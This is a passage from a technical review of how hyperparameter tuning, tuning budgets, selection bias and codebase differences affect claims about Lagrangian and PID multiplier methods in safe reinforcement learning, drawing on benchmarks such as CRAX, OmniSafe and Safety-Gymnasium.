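Tomilin and colleagues conclude that cost is largely insensitive to these choices and that return depends mostly on the shared settings. A plausible explanation is that the multiplier only has to reach the penalty at which cost meets the limit, and several learning rates may get it there if training is long enough. The agent's return under that penalty then depends on how well PPO learns. *Saute RL* (2022), which introduced the Sauté method, is consistent with this. It reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method built on TRPO, even after considerable tuning. On Car Goal, both averaged a return of 2.91.

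The main reason for doubt is the narrow range of values tested. The multiplier learning rates span only a factor of ten, whereas in the PID Lagrangian paper returns stayed relatively high across about three orders of magnitude of K_I before falling. Testing only 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01 in those experiments would have missed the fall. The nominal values also aren't comparable between the papers, because CRAX divides the violation by the episode length before updating λ. A learning rate of 3 therefore adds 0.015 to λ per unit of excess cost on Reacher Reach, which has 200 steps, but only 0.0015 on Point Push, which has 2,000.

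The CRAX sweep of PID control's integral gain covered a wider range, from 0.001 to 0.1, but another setting may have hidden the gain's effect. The configuration caps the integral at 1. If the cap applies to the running sum of violations, the integral term can add at most 0.1 to λ even at the largest gain. The sweep would then look flat whether or not the gain matters in general.

*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how much a conclusion can depend on the range of values tested. Its method learns from recorded data and searches for λ between zero and a maximum. On DroneCircle, where the cost limit was 1, maximum values of 2, 5 and 10 gave costs of 13.32, 0.23 and 0.00. Without the result for 2, the maximum would have appeared to hardly affect safety.

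In another recent experiment, the multiplier's step size determined whether the agent learned anything. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) tests a grid of cost limits and multiplier step sizes on an agent that chooses among multi-step skills, with three seeds per cell. At one cost limit, step sizes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.15 gave average returns of 0.607, 0.405, 0.203 and 0.000. These averages and their standard errors are what would result if each run either reached about 0.607 or earned nothing, with zero, one, two and three runs failing as the step size grew, rather than returns declining gradually in every run. Three runs per cell are too few to distinguish neighbouring step sizes, but the difference between 0.01 and 0.15 is hard to dismiss.

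The poor base configuration adds to the doubt about CRAX. An agent that has barely learned to push the box has less return to lose from an unsteady multiplier than one that scores 80. A sweep at a clip of 0.3 doesn't show whether multiplier learning rates of 3 and 30 would still perform similarly at 0.1. The ordinary update and PID control performed similarly at every clip on Point Push, which is somewhat reassuring, but that comparison used only one set of gains for each.

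On balance, the evidence supports a limited version of the first reading: in long CRAX runs, PPO's settings affect final return more than the multiplier settings tried. It doesn't support the general claim that multiplier settings matter little, and it gives even less support to the claim that a Lagrangian method as a whole is robust to its hyperparameters. Results with other algorithms further weaken that last claim. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that raising the policy's learning rate from 0.000005 to 0.0003 made SAC-Lagrangian's return on PointGoal1 collapse to about zero. SAC-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses past experience. The network that predicts cost also needed a floor at zero. Without it, predictions fell to about −800, although the true value had to lie between 0 and 100, and the policy learned to exploit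 the error because λ multiplied it.

Factorial sweeps that cross PPO settings with multiplier settings would show directly how the two interact, but few have been published. Tetteh and Fleming crossed two multiplier learning rates with three weights for their image-based signal, using three seeds per cell, but both settings act on the multiplier. The signal also never changed the measured violation by more than 0.004 cost units, which is too little for an interaction to be visible in the grid. Other researchers run grid searches but publish mainly the results for the settings they selected. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026), for example, reports using grid search to choose the settings with the highest return among policies that roughly met the cost limit. The full results of such searches could show how the settings interact.

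A grid of three clip values and three multiplier learning rates, with ten seeds per combination, would take 90 runs on CRAX. PPO completes 500 million steps on Reacher Reach in 13 minutes on one H100 GPU, so 90 runs at that speed would take about 20 hours. PPO-Lagrangian would take somewhat longer because it also trains a network to predict cost.

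## Tuning budgets and the treatment of baselines

A researcher who claims that a new multiplier rule beats an older one assumes that both had a similar chance to perform well. If the researcher tried ten hyperparameter settings for one method and only one for the other, the comparison partly measures the number of settings tried.

### What a tuning budget contains

A tuning budget is the number of training runs that a researcher spends on choosing settings:

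budget = configurations × seeds per configuration × tasks.

Testing ten configurations with three seeds each on two tasks takes 60 runs. Testing two configurations with 15 seeds each on two tasks also takes 60 runs but leaves most of the possible settings untried. The split between seeds and tasks matters too. When Patterson and colleagues simulated tuning on two of their six control tasks, the conclusions varied with 100 seeds per setting and varied more with three. With 100 seeds, tuning on three tasks instead of two made the conclusions notably more stable.

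Readers need more than the size of the tuning budget to judge a comparison. A paper should also report the range it searched, because a narrow range around a good value usually comes from an earlier search left out of the reported budget. It should give the rule for choosing the best configuration, who tuned the baseline and on which tasks, and whether the reported results come from fresh seeds or from the runs used to make that choice.

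### Why the best of ten looks too good

Suppose ten configurations are equally good, with a true average return of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 between runs. A researcher runs each three times and picks the highest average. Each average has a standard error of 10/√3 ≈ 5.8. The highest of ten such averages lies about 1.54 standard errors above the truth, so the bias is

1.54 × 5.8 ≈ 8.9 points.

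The best-scoring of the ten configurations will therefore appear to have a return of about 59, although all ten have a true return of 50. This bias of about 9 points grows to 14.5 with 100 configurations. With ten configurations and ten runs of each instead of three, it shrinks to 4.9.

If a new method's ten configurations and a baseline's single configuration are all equally good, and each gets three runs, then any of the eleven averages is equally likely to be the highest. The new method will therefore have the highest average in ten of every eleven such experiments.

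Running the winning configuration again with new seeds removes the bias, so its expected average is 50 however many configurations it beat. The new average is still noisy, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. If the configurations really differ, the better ones keep their real advantage in the new runs and lose only the part that came from luck.

Equal tuning budgets are a weaker safeguard, because two methods with ten configurations each get the same bias only if their results vary equally between seeds. If one has a standard deviation of 20 and the other 10, the noisier method will look 8.9 points better even when the two are equally good.

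*Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) measured the performance gap between tuning seeds and test seeds in ordinary reinforcement learning. One experiment tuned PPO on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum and a lower score is better. It compared random search with DEHB, an evolutionary search that stops weak configurations early. With one tuning seed, DEHB found settings that scored 71 during tuning but 341 on ten fresh seeds. The settings found by random search scored 78 during tuning and 137 on the fresh seeds.

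These gaps are too large to come from small fluctuations around a stable average. Eimer and colleagues also saw some seeds crash while others with the same settings did very well, so a search on one seed can easily pick a configuration that works only sometimes. Random search's test score improved to 99 with three tuning seeds, but DEHB's worsened to 465 on this task with five. A separate test is therefore still necessary when tuning averages over more seeds.

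Eimer and colleagues recommend giving the new method and its baselines the same tuning budget and the same test seeds. Keeping tuning seeds separate from test seeds takes almost no extra work. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper outside safe reinforcement learning, offsets its tuning seeds by 100,000 to do this.

### The best score at each budget

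Even with fresh seeds, the winner of a comparison can depend on how long the search lasted. Dodge, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed plotting the expected best score against the number of configurations tried. The researcher needs no extra runs, only the results of a random search that has already finished. If its B scores in increasing order are v₁ to v_B, the expected best of n trials is

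E(n) = Σ_j v_j [ (j/B)ⁿ − ((j − 1)/B)ⁿ ].

The bracketed term is the probability that v_j is the highest of n random draws from the B scores. With two draws from scores of 10, 20, 30 and 40, the probabilities are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so the expected highest score is 31.25.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee et al., 2020) proved that this estimate is too low on average, because the same trial can be drawn twice. Without repeats, the probability becomes C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(B, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and the expected best in the example rises to 33.3. In simulations based on real results, the original formula sometimes put the wrong model ahead. However, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan et al., 2021) compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led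 to the fewest wrong conclusions, possibly because they vary less. Either formula is more informative than a single best score.

In a text classification example from the 2019 paper, logistic regression had a higher expected accuracy than a neural network when fewer than ten tuning trials were run, but the neural network was better with more trials. If a paper reported only the best of 50 trials, a user who can run only five would not learn that logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy at that budget.

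The published CRAX sweeps are enough to compute a rough version of the same curve for safe reinforcement learning. The table uses the returns on Point Push after 300 million steps and the formula without repeats. PPO-Lagrangian has 11 configurations and FOCOPS has nine, because two of the 11 change PPO's clip setting and FOCOPS doesn't use a clip.

| Configurations tried | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian, clip left at 0.3 | FOCOPS |
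|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.0 | 27.9 | 46.4 |
| 2 | 53.1 | 39.8 | 49.8 |
| 3 | 62.7 | 47.7 | 50.8 |
| 4 | 69.0 | 53.6 | 51.4 |

FOCOPS is the better choice for someone who can try only one configuration, and PPO-Lagrangian is better for two or more. The numbers are only illustrative, because Tomilin and colleagues varied one setting at a time instead of sampling at random. They also ran three seeds per configuration, so the best scores are probably somewhat too high. One FOCOPS configuration had a cost of 26.4, but leaving it out lowers the last column by less than 2 points.

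The curve also helps address a reasonable objection to equal budgets, which is that methods have different numbers of settings. Ten trials can cover one learning rate well, but they cover the three gains of a PID controller only thinly. Someone who wants to know what PID control can achieve might therefore give it a larger budget. Trying three values of each gain, for example, takes 27 configurations, compared with three for the ordinary update.

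But this gives PID control nine times as many chances of a lucky result. In the earlier example with ten equally good configurations, the bias was 8.9 points. It would be 4.9 with three configurations and about 11.5 with 27. Fresh seeds would remove this bias, but anyone using PID control would still have to run the longer search. This extra work is a disadvantage of having more settings, and anyone claiming that a method needs little tuning should count it.

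Extra settings can also help. In the table, PPO-Lagrangian overtakes FOCOPS at the second trial when the search includes the clip, but only at the fourth when it doesn't. So no single budget is fair to methods with different numbers of settings. A curve of performance against number of trials lets a user with two trials and a developer with 200 each find the result for their own budget, provided the paper fixed sensible search ranges for every method beforehand.

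### Choosing a setting under a cost limit

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best configuration is usually the one with the highest return. With a cost limit, the choice is less obvious. In the CRAX sweep of PID control's proportional gain on Reacher Reach, a gain of 1 had the highest return, 30 had the lowest cost, and 10 had the highest return among the values with a cost of 25 or less. All three are plausible selection rules, but the returns of the chosen gains range from 40.5 to 81.2. A researcher who chooses the rule after seeing the results has another hidden way to tune.

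Selecting configurations for acceptable cost also introduces bias, because some meet the limit by chance. Suppose ten configurations all have a true average cost of 27, against a limit of 25, and a standard deviation of 5 between runs. That standard deviation is realistic. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the retitled 2026 revision of Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), reports standard deviations of cost from 0.6 to 8.4 at this limit in its navigation tasks. With three runs, each configuration has a 24% chance of averaging 25 or less. The chance that at least one of the ten appears to satisfy the limit is 94%, although none of them does. A configuration selected this way would still have an expected cost of 27 on new seeds.

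A chosen setting can also miss the limit for other reasons. Spoor and colleagues picked the best fixed multiplier for each limit from a smoothed curve of their sweep results. In the final runs on the Circle task with a limit of 25, agents with the chosen multiplier had an average cost of only 4.8, which Spoor and colleagues attribute to the smoothing. On Push the average was 28.1. Without these runs, readers would have assumed that both multipliers gave costs close to the limit.

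Outside a simulator, the search itself causes harm. Spoor and colleagues used runs of 35 million steps, which is 35,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. An agent that kept exactly to a cost of 25 per episode would still spend 875,000 steps in violation, and a search with 30 such runs would bring the total to about 26 million. Real robots train for far shorter periods, but the proportion is the same. A method that needs 30 trials to find a safe setting may cause more damage in total than a slightly less safe method that needs two.

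*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) explicitly assumes that training takes place in simulation or another controlled environment, where violations do no harm. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it means that the reported safety of the final policy excludes any violations during tuning.

### How recent papers tuned their methods and baselines

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 illustrate current practice, though they are too few to count as a survey. The ADRC paper and *SB-TRPO* each propose a method, while the other two compare existing methods. *SB-TRPO* modifies TRPO so that each update must achieve a set fraction of the largest possible cost reduction, and its baselines include several Lagrangian methods.

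| Study | Settings of the proposed method | Settings of the other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | One set for all tasks, plus sweeps on two tasks | OmniSafe's defaults for all tasks |
| Wagner and colleagues | One value of the required fraction for all tasks, plus a sweep from 0.6 to 0.9 | SafePO's defaults, with the cost limit changed to 0 |
| Spoor and colleagues | None proposed | 25 values for the fixed multiplier, one configuration for each automatic rule |
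| Tomilin and colleagues | None proposed | One configuration per method, with sweeps published separately |

In both papers that propose a method, the baselines in the main comparison ran at a library's default settings. Zhang and colleagues write that these parameters "are consistently applied across all tasks", which avoids the worst kind of unequal treatment, where authors retune their own method for each task. Their published sweeps also suggest that they did not choose the gains by picking the best result on RacecarGoal. Their main experiments use k_ap = 0.1 and k_ad = 0.01, but k_ap = 0.01 and k_ad = 1 each did better in the sweeps. However, their hyperparameter appendix lists the values without a search range or selection rule, so the amount of tuning is unknown.

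The settings that papers treat as defaults can also differ, even within one library. Zhang and colleagues ran PID control with a proportional gain of 0.1 and attribute their parameters to OmniSafe's defaults. Spoor and colleagues used the same library with a proportional gain of 0.0001 and call their setup "the most commonly used practical configuration", although this phrase may refer to leaving out the derivative term rather than to the gain values. A new method could beat one of these baselines and lose to the other.

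The choice of defaults matters most in *SB-TRPO*, because Wagner and colleagues set the cost limit to zero. Measured cost can't fall below zero, so the ordinary update can raise the multiplier λ but never lower it. They note that this makes Lagrangian methods highly sensitive to the initial multiplier, but they kept SafePO's defaults, which people normally use with a positive limit such as 25. If performance is that sensitive, a baseline run with one untuned starting value is weak evidence of how well the method could perform.

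In Wagner and colleagues' results on the harder version of Point Goal, TRPO-Lagrangian completed 79% of episodes without a violation, compared with 68% for SB-TRPO, but earned almost no reward in those episodes. SB-TRPO has a setting that trades safety for reward, and Wagner and colleagues show that changing it moves the results along a fairly smooth curve. They report that the baselines usually fall below this curve, which is stronger evidence for SB-TRPO than a single comparison. But each baseline appears at its default settings, and a different starting multiplier could have moved it closer to the curve or above it. They did rerun the baselines with a cost limit of 15, which made them less safe and modestly raised reward on the harder tasks.

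Neither of the two comparative studies promotes a new method, but their tuning budgets still affect the results. The unequal budgets in the study by Spoor and colleagues favour the fixed multiplier, which makes the cases where an automatic rule matched or beat it more convincing. In CRAX, no method was tuned before the main results, but this affected the methods unequally, because the default clip held back PPO-Lagrangian and had no effect on FOCOPS.

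Software libraries also differ in how they set parameters. OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms*, a documentation page, compares different libraries' implementations of three algorithms that have no cost limits. According to the page, Stable-Baselines3, a widely used general library, has separate parameters for each environment, while OmniSafe "maintains a consistent parameter set across all environments". Stable-Baselines3 had the higher average return in eight of the 18 comparisons with OmniSafe, so separate parameters did not guarantee better results. Because the libraries' code also differed, these figures can't show how much the tuning contributed.

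Using the same parameters on every task is a good way to test whether an algorithm transfers between tasks, but it gives a weak baseline for a claim of superiority, because nobody has tried to find out how well the older method could do on those tasks. Judging from the two papers that propose a method, whether the baseline was tuned as well remains largely untested.

### Methods that tune themselves

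One way to avoid a large tuning budget is to let the algorithm adjust its own settings during training. For example, the Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty weight instead of keeping it fixed, but it needs a learning rate and an initial value to do so. Similarly, the CRAX version of soft actor-critic adjusts its entropy coefficient automatically, but it needs a target for the policy's randomness, a learning rate and an initial value.

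Self-tuning the penalty weight is still worthwhile if the settings it introduces need less adjustment than the weight did. The same target or learning rate may suit many tasks even when the best penalty weight differs on each. Whether the new settings transfer across tasks therefore matters more than how many there are, and testing this requires experiments that vary them.

Recent work extends the idea to the multiplier rule's own settings. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2024 adaptive primal-dual method by Chen and colleagues among the attempts to improve multiplier tuning. They make a similar promise for ADRC, which computes its speed setting ω from a stability bound during training. The user must still choose three settings, k_ap, k_ad and c_r, the same number as PID control's gains.

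The automatic part also depends on noisy measurements. To compute the bound, the algorithm estimates how strongly disturbances respond to cost, using

L₁ ≈ max over t of | (ẍ(t + 1) − ẍ(t)) / (x(t + 1) − x(t)) |,

where x is the measured cost and ẍ its acceleration. If two successive costs are almost equal, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can become huge. Taking the maximum then preserves that value for the rest of training. An implementation can guard against this with a cap or some smoothing, but these would be further settings. The ablation results give some support to the automatic ω: removing it raised the violation rate on RacecarGoal from 33% to 54%. With the large differences between seeds on that task, and very probably one run per row, that is weak evidence.

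Eimer and colleagues tested a more general form of self-tuning called PB2, which trains several agents at once and changes their settings during training. PB2 can in principle find a schedule that outperforms any fixed setting, but in most runs with the larger search spaces it changed the settings at most once. With one tuning seed on Pendulum, where lower scores are again better, PB2 reached 78 during tuning, but the settings it found scored 841 on fresh seeds. This result doesn't carry over directly to ADRC, which computes ω anew in every run, but it shows that automatic tuning can overfit to a single run as easily as manual tuning can.

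### What equal treatment would cost

Compute is the most common practical reason for leaving baselines untuned. Each run in the study by Spoor and colleagues took about 23 hours on one processor core, so all 2,480 runs took about 57,000 core-hours, or 148 days on a 16-core machine. The CRAX evaluation took two weeks on one H100 GPU. It covers eight methods, 24 combinations of task and level, and ten seeds, which makes 1,920 runs averaging about ten minutes each.

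Tuning one method by trying ten configurations on eight tasks with three seeds each takes 240 runs. Testing the best shared configuration on every task with ten fresh seeds takes another 80.

| | Per run | 320 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, at the speed reported by Spoor and colleagues | 23 core-hours | 7,360 core-hours, or 19 days on 16 cores |
| CRAX, at its average speed | about 10 minutes on one GPU | a little over two days |

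Fair tuning is possible on the older simulator, although it takes a lot of compute. Spoor and colleagues spent about 46,000 core-hours on the fixed multipliers alone. Tuning and testing both automatic rules in this way would have taken less than a third of that. Their sweep had a different purpose, to map the tradeoff between return and cost, but it shows that a university group can run experiments of this size.

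A search can also be much smaller than the usual grid. On three video games from the Procgen benchmark, Eimer and colleagues gave DEHB a budget of 64 full training runs. Its settings ranked slightly better on average than those the algorithm's developers had chosen with 810 runs. Researchers who can't do even 64 runs can at least give the baseline and the new method the same sweep for any shared setting, as Stooke and colleagues did with K_I in 2020.

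## Whether the result survives a change of codebase

Researchers who use a published multiplier rule often run it in different software from the original. A robustness claim is useful to them only if it also holds in the new implementation, where a setting with the same name may do something different.

### Rerunning, reimplementing and testing on new tasks

Rerunning the original code with new seeds shows whether the published numbers depended on luck or on undocumented settings. It can't expose a programming error, because the rerun contains the same error. Rerunning the code also gets harder with time. Stooke and colleagues published their code, but their experiments need Safety Gym, a benchmark that OpenAI tested on macOS Mojave and Ubuntu 16.04 and has since archived. According to SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents by openai*, OpenAI has also archived the algorithms it released with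 the benchmark.

Reimplementing a method from its published description shows whether the description is complete. If the new version gives different results from the old one, either may contain the mistake. Testing in new environments shows whether the claim holds beyond the tasks used to develop the method.

CRAX changes the code and the tasks at once. If PID control performs well there, that is strong evidence for the result, because it has held up under both changes, but poor performance could be due to either the code or the tasks.

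Reproducing a robustness claim in another codebase requires repeating the hyperparameter sweep, because two codebases can produce matching scores at one setting and different scores at all the others.

### How much code alone can change PPO

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that most of PPO's advantage in return over its predecessor, TRPO, came from additions in standard PPO code that researchers had treated as minor details in their papers, such as rescaling rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. Engstrom and colleagues showed this by training both algorithms with and without the additions. Researchers had generally credited PPO's advantage to clipping.

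A comparison of two multiplier rules can go wrong in the same way if the rules come from different codebases. Differences in reward scaling are a particular risk, because λ sets how many units of reward offset one unit of cost.

OmniSafe's documentation page *On-Policy Algorithms* has a more recent comparison, which tests OmniSafe's version of PPO against those of two general libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3, on the velocity tasks. None of the three versions enforces a cost limit.

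| Task | OmniSafe | Tianshou | Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,296 | 2,607 | 1,781 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,507 | 6,299 | 5,075 |
| Hopper | 2,680 | 1,835 | 839 |
| Humanoid | 1,106 | 677 | 763 |
| Swimmer | 113 | 38 | 274 |
| Walker2d | 3,806 | 3,748 | 3,304 |

The ratio of PPO's highest return to its lowest across libraries ranges from 1.15 on Walker2d to 7 on Swimmer. The standard deviations are large, so chance explains some of the gaps, and the libraries may also have used different hyperparameters. Still, PPO evidently doesn't have a single level of performance across libraries.

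OmniSafe offers this comparison as evidence that its algorithms are credible. The comparison shows that the library's PPO is competitive, with the highest return on four of the six tasks. But it covers only algorithms without cost limits, so it can't show whether the multiplier code is correct.

### Five versions of the Lagrangian method

The table lists settings from five sources. A dash means there is no confirmed value.

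| Source | Initial λ | Multiplier step | Objective divided by 1 + λ | Policy network | PPO clip | Cost used to update λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | – | – | – | 2 layers of 256 | – | Episode total |
| Stooke and colleagues | 0 | Plain step, K_I varied | Yes | 2 layers of 512 and a memory layer | 0.1 | Episode total |
| SafePO's documentation | 0.001 | Adam, rate 0.035 | Yes | 64 units per layer, 256 for Doggo and Ant | 0.2 | Episode total |
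| OmniSafe | – | Choice of optimiser | – | 2 layers of 64 | – | Episode total |
| Tomilin and colleagues | 0 | Rate 3 | – | 4 layers of 32 | 0.3 | Average per step |

The three confirmed clip settings are all different. The clip strongly affected return in the CRAX sweeps, so moving a multiplier rule from one of these codebases to another and using the new codebase's default clip could change return by a large amount for reasons unrelated to the rule.

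The multiplier's optimiser matters at least as much as its learning rate. The plain rule multiplies the violation by the learning rate η, so a violation ten times larger moves λ ten times further. Adam divides a running average of recent violations by a running measure of their typical size, so the size of the violation largely cancels and each update moves λ by at most about the learning rate.

The table below shows both rules applied to the costs from the earlier worked example, with a limit of 25, a learning rate of 0.035 and a starting value of 0.001. Adam uses its usual averaging coefficients.

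| Update | Measured cost | λ with the plain rule | λ with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 1.75 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 45 | 2.45 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 20 | 2.28 | 0.090 |

After three updates, λ is 25 times larger with the plain rule than with Adam. At the third update, cost is below the limit, so the plain rule lowers λ, but Adam raises it again because its running average still contains the earlier violations.

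This affects how to read the comparison by Spoor and colleagues. Their learning rate for the ordinary update was nominally 350 times PID control's integral gain. If that update used Adam, as SafePO's does, it raised λ by about 0.035 each time. At a violation of 50, that was only about seven times as much as PID control's integral term added.

Dividing the objective by 1 + λ also affects the relative weight of PPO's entropy bonus, which is usually outside the division. Without the division, the reward and cost terms are larger by a factor of 1 + λ, but the bonus is unchanged. If Adam also trains the policy, the overall size of the objective matters little, so omitting the division is roughly equivalent to dividing the entropy coefficient by 1 + λ. At λ = 4, a coefficient of 0.005 would act like one of 0.001. PPO-Lagrangian's return on Point Push depended heavily on this coefficient, so a programmer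 who left out the division could mistake poor exploration for a fault in the multiplier rule.

### When the formula and the code disagree

The opening comment in OmniSafe's source code for PID control gives an update formula that adds the proportional, integral and derivative terms to the previous λ. The code below it computes λ from those three terms without adding the previous value, as Stooke and colleagues do.

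Suppose K_P is 0.02, the other gains are zero, and cost stays 50 above the limit. Without smoothing, the code sets λ to 1 and keeps it there. With a learning rate of 1, the formula in the comment would instead give 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is integral control, the method the proportional term was supposed to improve on. The comment also names the researchers behind constrained policy optimisation, an earlier method, as the PID paper's authors.

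OmniSafe's page on Lagrangian methods has a similar problem. The objective it gives omits the cost limit, although the update for λ just below it is correct. These errors don't affect OmniSafe's own results, but they would affect anyone who reimplemented the methods from the formulas.

The same gains can also behave differently because of smoothing. OmniSafe's code passes the violation through a moving average before multiplying it by K_P. With a coefficient of 0.95, the value in the PID paper, a sudden violation has 5% of its full effect at the first update and takes 14 updates to reach half. Tomilin and colleagues list smoothing only for the derivative term. If CRAX doesn't smooth the proportional term, that term responds to the full violation at the first update.

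OmniSafe's code also has a switch that caps λ at 1. With the switch on, a violation of 50 and a gain K_P of 0.1 give λ = 1 instead of 5 once the moving average has caught up. A sweep of K_P could then look flat because most values push λ to the cap.

Some versions give the controller a different input. The code for CVPO, another safe reinforcement learning method, includes PID baselines that update λ from a neural network's estimate of future cost instead of the measured total. According to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms, the estimate is stable only if all episodes have the same length. This is one reason the developers changed the simulation's time steps and let episodes end only at the step limit. Anyone who took a baseline from this code would be testing a different controller on modified tasks.

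### A gain needs a unit

CRAX uses K_P = 10, while the PID paper uses 0.25 and 1. The CRAX gain looks much stronger but is probably weaker, because CRAX divides the violation by the episode length, T, before applying the gain:

λ_P = K_P (J_C/T − d/T) = (K_P/T)(J_C − d).

Here λ_P is the proportional part of λ. With 1,000-step episodes, a gain of 10 on per-step cost is equivalent to a gain of 0.01 on the episode total. The next table converts the gains from four studies and shows the λ_P that each would eventually produce if cost stayed 50 above the limit.

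| Source | K_P as reported | K_P on the episode total | λ at a violation of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stooke and colleagues | 0.25 and 1 | 0.25 and 1 | 12.5 and 50 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Tomilin and colleagues | 10 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Spoor and colleagues | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

The four studies describe their controllers with the same name, yet the strongest proportional response is 10,000 times the weakest.

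The first row is uncertain because Stooke and colleagues list a cost scaling of one tenth without explaining where it applies. If the scaling applies to the controller, the gains become 0.025 and 0.1, and the values of λ become 1.25 and 5. If it applies to the costs the policy learns from, the gains stay as listed, but each unit of λ may penalise unsafe behaviour only a tenth as much.

CRAX has a similar complication because it multiplies rewards by 0.1, which could make its controller stronger than the table suggests. However, CRAX also normalises advantages, which could cancel the scaling if it does so before combining reward and cost.

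Because T differs between tasks, a single CRAX setting doesn't have the same strength everywhere.

| CRAX tasks | Steps per episode | K_P = 10, converted to the episode total |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 200 | 0.05 |
| Lift | 500 | 0.02 |
| Goal, Circle, Height | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Push, Pathway, Velocity | 2,000 | 0.005 |

At the same excess cost per episode, the controller responds ten times more strongly on Reacher Reach than on Point Push. The main CRAX results therefore test a single setting per method only if the setting is expressed in per-step units. Reproducing them in OmniSafe would require four different values of K_P.

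The conversion is exact only when every episode runs to its full length. Suppose a walking robot falls after 100 steps with a cost of 20. A controller that uses episode totals compares 20 with a limit of 25 and lowers λ, while one that averages over the steps taken compares 0.2 with a limit of 0.025 and raises λ. No conversion factor can make the two controllers equivalent, because they enforce different constraints.

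A robust range therefore can't be interpreted without its units. CRAX's sweep covered K_P from 1 to 30, and cost on Point Goal stayed within about 3 units of the limit throughout. A reader who applied this range to a controller based on episode totals and set K_P to 10 would get λ = 500 at a violation of 50. Cost would then have 99.8% of the weight in the objective, and the task reward would barely influence what the agent learns. For a robustness claim to be usable, the paper needs to report whether cost is a total or an average, how the code scales rewards and costs, and how much data it collects between updates.

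### PPO-Lagrangian on the same task in two codebases

Tomilin and colleagues checked their PPO-Lagrangian against OmniSafe's on the ant velocity task, which both benchmarks can set up in nearly the same way. They turned off CRAX's reward scaling, shortened its episodes from 2,000 steps to 1,000 and used a cost limit of 25. They trained ten seeds in each codebase for 2 million steps.

The final returns and costs were similar, but the return plateaued at about 3,000 after about 1.0 million steps in CRAX and about 1.9 million in OmniSafe. CRAX also overshot the cost limit less. If training had stopped after a million steps, the method would have appeared to perform differently in the two codebases.

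The curves differed from the start, with returns of about −10 in CRAX and −175 in Safety-Gymnasium. Both tasks penalise large actions. CRAX clips each action to the permitted range before calculating the penalty, whereas OmniSafe penalises the action the agent requested, even if the simulator then clips it. The gap closed as the policies moved away from their initial actions. The two versions also had different networks, optimiser defaults and contact physics, so the faster learning can't be attributed to any one of them.

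The matching final return is weaker evidence than it looks, because the speed limit largely determines the return an agent can get. Any method that learns to run just below the limit will have a similar return. In OmniSafe's benchmark results after 10 million steps, 12 of the 16 constrained algorithms had returns between 2,900 and 3,300 on this task. Since returns are this similar across different algorithms, they should also be similar across two versions of the same algorithm.

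PPO-Lagrangian reached 3,262 in those results, with an average cost of 12. Its cost was still oscillating around the limit at 2 million steps but was well below it after 10 million.

Tomilin and colleagues present the comparison as a sanity check, and it does make a gross error in CRAX's PPO-Lagrangian unlikely. But it doesn't test PID control or more than one value of any hyperparameter, so it provides little evidence about whether a robustness claim holds in another codebase.

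### Scores from different versions of a benchmark

Many tasks in Safety-Gymnasium have nearly the same names as their predecessors in Safety Gym, but scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. Ji and colleagues replaced the interface to the simulator and adjusted the models of the Point and Car robots to stop them from oscillating excessively. A robot that moves more smoothly may reach more goals and hit fewer hazards even if the algorithm is the same.

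CRAX differs more from the original. Its Point is a sphere that can move in any direction, while Safety Gym's Point has to turn before it can drive in a new direction. CRAX's Goal and Push tasks take place in a walled arena. Tomilin and colleagues deliberately made the tasks harder and warn against comparing absolute scores on them with published Safety-Gymnasium results.

Rankings are more likely to survive such changes. In Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues found that TRPO-Lagrangian kept 57% of unconstrained PPO's return on the six Point tasks and PPO-Lagrangian kept 35%. OmniSafe's results cover four of these tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, all except the two pushing tasks. The corresponding averages are 34% and 20%, both lower but in the same order.

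The ranking is less stable for the Car robot. In Safety Gym, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian each kept 37% of PPO's return. In OmniSafe's results, they kept 21% and 13% respectively, mostly because of a large gap on one task, CarGoal1. With three seeds per task in the original study, it's hard to tell whether the ranking changed because of the software or by chance.

### Does the advantage of PID control recur?

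The original result was that proportional control reduces violations during training. Tomilin and colleagues measured this in CRAX with

V = average over training of max(0, J_C − d) / d,

which is the average excess cost as a fraction of the limit. This is the sum used by Stooke and colleagues divided by the limit and the number of measurements, so the two papers measured essentially the same thing.

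V was lower for PID control than for PPO-Lagrangian on every easiest-level task where either method broke the limit. No method broke it on Humanoid Height or Walker Pathway, so V could differ on at most six tasks. If it differed on all six and the two methods were equally good, PID control would have only a 1 in 64 chance of having the lower V every time. Each result is also an average over ten seeds. This is good evidence that PID control's advantage held up when the code and tasks changed together.

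PID control achieved this without learning much more slowly than PPO-Lagrangian. Tomilin and colleagues also divided each method's average return over training by the best final return of any constrained method on that task. The mean was 0.48 for PID control and 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian. PID control was ahead on Point Circle and Humanoid Velocity, and PPO-Lagrangian on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway.

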